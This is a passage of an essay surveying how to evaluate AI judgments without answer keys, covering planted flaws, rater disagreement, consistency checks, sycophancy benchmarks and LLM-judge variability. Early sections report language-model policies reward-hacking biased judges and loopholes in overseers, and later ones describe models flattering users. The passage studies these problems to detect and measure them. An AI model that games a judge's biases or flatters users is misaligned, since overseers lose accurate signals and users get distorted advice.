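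| Ignores bad words | Yes | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Underweights bad words | No | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Underweights bad words | Yes | 2.60 | 2.40 |

After ordinary training, all four scores are similar. Without a critic, adding the extra incentive makes the true scores fall sharply, while both overseers still estimate them at about 4.

The last row shows how this test can mislead. The critic does nothing to correct an overseer's weighting, yet the true score fell only slightly, because the language model failed to find the loophole. When the researchers replaced the model with a program that sampled possible clues and kept the best, the score in the same situation fell to 1.16. Passing the test therefore shows only that a method holds up against an attacker as strong as the one used.

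The researchers also wrote the flaws themselves, so they knew in advance which one the critic would cover. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws people bring to an open-ended task, but a researcher can impose some of them. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. Their own judgments, made with enough time and all the facts, could then serve as the answer key.

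### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known bias into an LLM judge. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$R = J + \alpha b,$$

where $J$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. They usually set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The feature might be particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing or praise of the answer itself. The policy learns from the total, but the researchers record $J$ and $b$ separately. They can therefore see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus, without having to infer it from a disagreement between a gold judge and the training judge.

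They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between $R$ and $J$ is large enough and enough of the high-scoring answers contain the feature. The thresholds for both are a convention, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most common date. The possible dates spanned 142 steps in one run and fewer than 50 in each of the others.

A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. The table compares the start of hacking with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer did.

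| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

On both tasks, hacking began sooner when the feature was more closely associated with good answers. If the order were random, this would happen on both tasks about one time in 36. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also makes such features more common, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner. If so, it could be dangerous for a judge to overvalue sympathy in advice to the siblings, because good advice is often sympathetic.

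CHERRL also lets researchers test methods for detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without $J$ or $b$. The agent compared early answers with late ones and placed the start of hacking within 20 steps of the reference date on average. Monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

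The policy could still learn to fool the ordinary judge, as another policy fooled gpt-oss-120b, which would make $J$ misleading. The planted biases are also fairly obvious and come one at a time, so a detector that finds them might miss a subtle preference in a real judge.

### Waiting for the answer

Some questions are open when a supervisor considers them but are settled later. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing a model on research finished after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A researcher could give an agent the notes and code from a completed project and compare how well it continues the work with how well people did. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so more finished research is available for testing them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking agents to forecast related events, to see whether the agents allow for evidence that could all be wrong for the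 same reason.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to research judgment. It tests whether a model can predict which of two research ideas works better, using 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's cutoff. On 45 of the harder pairs, groups of five specialists were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. These experts could not have provided the correct answers, so waiting for results can test judgments that sandwiching can't.

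*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and human experts predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Models predicted 14% to 26% of the outcomes correctly, similar to the experts' roughly 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A supervisor could therefore use the experts' confidence to decide which of their predictions to trust, but couldn't use the models' confidence in the same way.

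Simple rules can also do fairly well on such tests. *TasteVal* (2026) has models predict the scores of machine-learning experiments and compares their predictions with those of rules such as repeating the best score so far. A model that can't beat those rules has shown little judgment.

A delayed answer can leak if early results circulated before the cutoff. Published work also overrepresents ideas that succeeded. A benchmark result may show which method scored higher but not why. Some questions, such as the siblings' disagreement about values, never get an answer.

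### A worked design: does the conclusion follow from the data?

Judging whether a paper's conclusion follows from its data is an open-ended task, and experts often do it badly. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a trial in which researchers put nine major errors into papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the errors on average. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. Expert approval is therefore an unreliable standard for grading such judgments, but a researcher who plants a flaw knows that a correct review should find it.

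Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted flaws in 133 papers by breaking the link between results and conclusions, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. For comparison, they also made harmless edits, such as changing the spelling. None of the AI reviewers responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits. To check that their measures could detect a good reviewer, they added comments about the flaws to some reviews and lowered those reviews' scores. The measures detected the difference.

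Newer systems do better, at least on other planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. *ProReviewer* (2026) found only 27% of the errors in 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers, but it uses a small model. Planting errors that are hard enough to find takes care. Researchers put 100 errors into ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). Current models found the first set so easily that the researchers had to start again, and they made the flaws subtler by deleting text as well as altering it.

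These studies suggest a design for testing whether a critic helps people outside a field judge its papers.

Researchers choose 120 papers that appeared after the models' training cutoff and drop any whose conclusion specialists already doubt. Other specialists make two versions of each paper, one with a flaw that breaks the link between data and conclusion and one with harmless edits of about the same length. The flaw might be a claim extended to patients the study left out, or a deleted description of a necessary control group. Three more specialists must agree that, given the flaw, the data no longer support the conclusion, because Dycke and Gurevych's annotators agreed only weakly on whether edits had damaged a paper's soundness.

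**Groups.** The readers are scientists from other fields, in three groups of 120. Each reader gets ten papers and never sees both versions of the same paper. For each paper, the reader accepts or rejects the conclusions and names the most serious problem.

| Group | Help |
|---|---|
| Alone | None |
| Open consultancy | A model's own verdict and its reasons |
| Critic | The same verdict and reasons, with a second model's objections |

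A smaller group of specialists works without help. If they do no better than the readers working alone, the method has no gap to close. The researchers also tell a few readers what the planted flaw is. If those readers still accept the conclusion, the flaw is too mild or too technical for the test.

**Measure.** Each group's score is

$$D = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{flawed}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{harmless edits}).$$

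Suppose readers alone reject 40% of flawed papers and 25% of harmless versions, so $D$ is 0.15. With a critic, they reject 75% of the flawed papers and 60% of the harmless versions. They catch almost twice as many flawed papers, but $D$ is still 0.15, because the critic has only made them more suspicious. In a study without harmless versions, only the rise from 40% to 75% would be visible, and the critic would appear to help.

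**What would count against the critic.** The method fails if $D$ with the critic is not at least 0.1 higher than with open consultancy, or if it is no higher than the $D$ of the model's own verdicts. With this many readers, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about ±0.08, and somewhat more because one reader's judgments tend to be alike. The most revealing cases are the flawed papers that the model wrongly accepts, since a reader who simply defers to the model will accept all of them. If readers with the critic don't reject a larger share of these than of the sound papers the model accepts, the critic isn't helping them catch the model's mistakes.

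Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a first model trained to get flawed papers accepted. If the benefit disappears, the critic helps only when the first model hasn't been trained to mislead.

Planted flaws may still differ from the mistakes scientists make. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer who misses flaws under controlled conditions will also miss them in real papers, though one who catches them may still fail on real papers. The first claim is a little strong, because some real mistakes are more obvious than planted ones. A second set of papers, whose conclusions other scientists overturned after the cutoff, would help show how much this difference matters.

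### Whether a hidden answer defeats the purpose

Planting a flaw in a paper gives the researcher a known answer to check against, but the reader and the models still have no test to run. They have to decide whether a flaw is serious in a paper that probably has several minor ones. The paper may also have confident prose and famous authors. Standard math problems have none of these features. If a critic helps with math but not with papers, researchers can add the features one at a time to find out which one made the difference.

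The harder limit is that people can plant only flaws they can recognize. No physicist in 1880, for example, could have planted belief in the ether as an error. Waiting for the answer to a question can expose some mistakes that all experts share, but only if the answer eventually arrives.

None of these designs gives researchers a right answer to questions about values. A commenter on Cotra's post made a similar point about sandwiching on medical advice, where people largely agree on what good advice is. In the siblings' case, a researcher could plant a false claim about their mother's health and see whether a critic helps them notice it, but couldn't plant a mistake about how much her independence matters without already knowing how much it matters.

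## Measuring quality when informed people disagree

On a question of values, researchers have no correct answer that they can plant in a test or wait to learn. They can still compare a model's judgments with those of many informed people. What the comparison shows depends on why those people disagree.

### Why raters disagree

Suppose ten people read a model's advice to the siblings and four of them call it bad. One skimmed it. Another assumed that the mother can no longer cook for herself, which wasn't in the question. The other two understood the question and the advice, but put her freedom to choose ahead of her safety. More raters would average out the carelessness, and a clearer question would remove the ambiguity, but the difference in values would remain.

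*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes questions that leave out context from questions that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Adding context is usually harmless, but defining a concept can decide the dispute. For example, defining "good advice" as advice that puts safety first settles the siblings' disagreement in favor of one of them.

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for its causes in two collections of people's choices between chat replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of the pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the pairs with disagreement and noted the likely causes, often several per pair. Reply length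 was a likely cause in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first collection and 44% from the second, and two reasonable readings of the prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a reply, which some raters missed or minded less than others, were a likely cause in 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' personal preferences and not from their errors. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their list of causes doesn't include random clicking. Two replies nearly always differ in length or style, so someone looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if a rater clicked at random.

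*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict. One way to tell them apart is to give raters the same items again a few weeks later. Careless raters will contradict themselves more often than people with settled values. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that an LLM judge's scores can change from one run to the next, so LLM judges need this test too. If raters are consistent and still disagree after researchers supply the missing facts, they probably have different values.

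### Agreement beyond chance

Raters can agree often simply because one answer is common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For yes/no ratings, $D_o$ is the share of items on which two raters differ, and $D_e$ is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same formula works with more than two raters and when some ratings are missing.

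Suppose two raters label 100 pieces of advice "good" or "bad" and differ on 16. If half of all their ratings are "good", random pairs of ratings would differ 50.3% of the time, so alpha is $1 - 0.16/0.503 = 0.68$. If 90% are "good", random pairs would differ only 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 0.12. The raters agree on 84 pieces of advice either way, but in the 90% case they agree on only 2 of the 18 that at least one of them called bad.

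When three members of Zhang's team separately listed the causes of disagreement, their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for one collection and 0.62 for the other, so even the reasons for a disagreement are partly a matter of judgment.

Alpha can't show why raters disagree, because careless raters and raters with opposed values can produce the same figure. A high alpha also can't show that raters are right, because people can agree on something false, as physicists did in 1880 about the existence of the ether.

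### The noise ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits how well any judge can score against their labels. Suppose each rater matches the majority view of the population 70% of the time on every item, independently of the others. If researchers use the majority vote of three raters as the label, it matches the population's majority with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

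A perfect judge, meaning one that always gives the population's majority view, therefore scores 78.4%. This limit is called the noise ceiling. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the raters' errors, scores

$$0.9 \times 0.784 + 0.1 \times 0.216 \approx 0.727.$$

The second term counts the cases where the judge gets credit because it and the label are both wrong. Someone who saw only the 72.7% might think the judge was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

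A fourth rater, also right 70% of the time, would do worse than either judge, matching the label on only 61% of items. A judge can therefore beat a typical person without being perfect, so agreement between people isn't an upper limit on a judge's score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a July audit of LLM judges, reports such a case. On technical answers, the best judge scored 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, and people scored 0.56. On a dataset of general instructions, the best judge scored 0.75 and people scored 0.92, so the judge clearly had room to improve.

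The ceiling also depends on how disagreement is spread across items. Suppose everyone agrees on 40% of the items and the population is split almost evenly on the rest. Each rater still matches the majority about 70% of the time, but a majority vote of three raters does no better, and adding a few more barely helps. Researchers need several ratings of each item to see how disagreement is spread. WritingPreferenceBench has no human score, so its ceiling is unknown.

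All of these calculations treat the majority view as the truth. A judge that reaches the ceiling matches what most people think about the siblings' question, but the minority may have an equally good case.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

A model can predict what share of people would give each answer instead of choosing one label. If 60% of informed people would favor the care home, a prediction of 90% correctly identifies the majority answer but is 30 points too high.

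In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict the split among human raters on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chat replies. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. On items where at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons. On random samples, they came closer in 62% of comparisons but were no better at identifying which items people would disagree about.

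Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single correct answer makes a model worse at recognizing when several views are reasonable. If so, training on checkable tasks directly harms performance on open-ended ones. But four of the five reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and Huan and colleagues found that imitation alone can damage unrelated skills. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because asking the ordinary models to reason first improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons on the contested items.

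Reward models have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and 1.34 when raters had strong preferences on both sides. Training on each rater's choice separately didn't solve the problem. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each reply distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better.

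Raters can also mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 50 think either is. If everyone has to choose one answer and 40 of those 50 choose "yes", the result is 70% "yes". If only 10 of them do, it is 40%. An LLM judge could match these people exactly on which answers are reasonable and still appear to disagree with them, just because it breaks ties differently.

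In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. When they selected the judge that agreed best with raters who had to pick a single answer, it sometimes performed as much as 31% worse than the judge they selected using all the answers raters considered reasonable.

Someone still has to turn these ratings into a decision. In the example, 80 people accept "yes" as an answer and 70 accept "no". A website that removes comments when at least half its raters accept "yes" would remove this one, and one that requires 90% would keep it. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the cutoff as a matter of policy.

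### Checks that need no answer key

Some pairs of answers can't both be right, whatever the truth is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wrote this as a general rule. If questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are related in a known way $P$, their true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ must be related in a known way $Q$:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

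A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If a model's answers break this rule, at least one is wrong, but this consistency check doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. When the researchers did this to 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of them. A search that targeted failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. In another test, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added a crime to the suspect's record.

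These checks assume that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it. On questions of value, they can show only that a model's answers are inconsistent with each other. Choosing the checks can also require value judgments. Almost everyone agrees that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect, but people may disagree about whether the mother's religion should affect the advice to her children.

### Flattery that factual tests missed

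A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Sycophancy tests used to check mainly whether a model would agree with a user's stated belief, for example that Nice is the capital of France. These tests need a right answer, so they can't cover questions like "Did I treat my brother badly?"

The benchmark *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested for flattery in personal advice. It compared 11 models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with replies from people. GPT-4o classified the replies and matched human labels at least 83% of the time.

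| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

Factual tests had done little to predict this. Cheng and colleagues found high rates of sycophancy in GPT-4o and the lowest rates in Gemini, while an earlier study of factual sycophancy had found the reverse. Such comparisons are rough because the studies differ, and sometimes the model versions do too. But Cheng and colleagues also tested two Llama models that others had tuned for truthfulness. The smaller one remained highly sycophantic, and the larger one validated users much less but still often accepted their framing.

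The benchmark also includes a consistency check. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where readers had decided the writer was not. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude and Gemini and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

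Some of those double verdicts were reasonable. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewritten post leaves out the insult that started the argument, a fair reader might clear both writers. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

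"Sycophancy" may also be the wrong word for the verdicts. Cheng and colleagues retold the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer seemed involved. The rate at which GPT-4o cleared both people only fell from 40% to 35%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate went from 67% to 68%. If the models were mainly flattering the user, these rates should have fallen further, unless the models inferred that the user was the person in the story. The verdicts may simply follow whichever account the model reads. The comforting language did fall sharply. GPT-4o validated both sides in 69% of cases with the original wording and 29% in the third person, so that part of the benchmark looks more like a measure of flattery.

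The comparison with people can't show how much comfort a model should give. Reddit commenters can be blunt, and a model kinder than they are isn't necessarily a worse adviser. Cheng and colleagues leave open what the ideal behavior is.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Two advisers can both reason well and reach opposite conclusions. *MoReBench* therefore scores how a model reasons about 1,000 moral scenarios, regardless of the conclusion it reaches. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per scenario, and a second expert reviewed each scenario's list. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify everyone affected or to explain how two duties conflict. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, marks which criteria the model's written reasoning meets.

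On average, the 14 models met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations logically. Part of that difference may arise because reasoning with very little content can still be free of harmful advice.

The models' overall scores had almost no correlation with their scores on other benchmarks, including the math test AIME 25 and the coding test LiveCodeBench (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). *MoReBench* concludes that math and code benchmarks can't predict moral reasoning. But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The result is a good reason not to assume that moral reasoning improves with math, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

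The scores also depend on how much reasoning a model writes out, because longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, but when the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of five families. The adjustment is severe, since it halves the score of a model that writes twice as much. Some companies also release only summaries of their models' reasoning. *MoReBench* contrasts Gemini 2.5 Pro's success in math and coding contests with its result on the logical criteria, of which it met 26.9%. But a summary could have left out reasoning that would have met more of these criteria.

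To check that the criteria didn't favor one conclusion, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for both sides of 30 scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers randomly chose which side went into which of two sets. The sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. But the averages could match even if every list of criteria favored one side, because the favored pieces would be spread across both sets. Comparing the two scores within each scenario would be a better test.

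In a companion set of 150 scenarios, models have to reason within a given moral theory. They scored 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 56.7% on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept. Specifying the theory removes much of the disagreement about values, since a utilitarian can recognize good Kantian reasoning. But a developer still has to decide which theory a model should use when advising the siblings.

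### When a different judge gives a different result

Most of these methods use an LLM judge at some point, so changing the judge can change the score even if the advice stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang measured this by giving ten judges the same answers from four datasets with human labels.

| Dataset | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
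| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, general instructions | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, people's preferences | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The larger Qwen judge was much better on the adversarial pairs, but no better on general instructions or technical answers. No judge was best on every dataset. Better judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the researchers swapped the answers.

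Asking the same judge several times helped little because it tended to repeat its errors. If the correlation between errors is $\rho$, then $K$ votes are worth roughly

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K - 1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The MiniMax judges had correlations of about 0.7 on LLMBar, so five votes were worth about 1.3. Combining judges from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

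Letting two judges debate produced much larger changes. The smallest Qwen judge became about 30 points more accurate when it debated a strong judge. But the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so some of the gain may have come from replacing unreadable verdicts. Yang and colleagues recommend publishing the raw outputs, the handling of unreadable ones, and the correlation between errors along with any score.

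The audit could identify the better judge because its datasets had labels. No such labels exist for advice to the siblings, but a developer can still check whether a result holds with several judges. Cheng and colleagues repeated their scoring with other judge models and reached the same conclusions. Their results are therefore less likely to depend on GPT-4o's quirks, although all the judges could share a bias.

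### Whose judgment should count

The choice of raters can decide the result even when everyone rates carefully. Suppose 60% of people who have cared for an elderly parent would favor the care home, but only 30% of people over 80 would. A panel with four carers for every person over 80 would favor the care home 54% to 46%, while a panel with equal numbers of each would oppose it 55% to 45%. Adding raters in the same proportions would make each result more precise but wouldn't show which panel to use.

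Panels of real people also reflect the views of particular groups. More than half of the experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench* were from the United States, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit judgments reflect Western and American norms. Predicting the full range of opinion preserves minority views, but someone still has to decide whom to survey.

A developer could avoid choosing a panel by fitting the advice to each user's values. The model might then tell one sibling that the care home is the right choice and the other that it is the wrong one. A benchmark for personalized advice could count both answers as successes, while a test like the one in *ELEPHANT* could count them as sycophancy.
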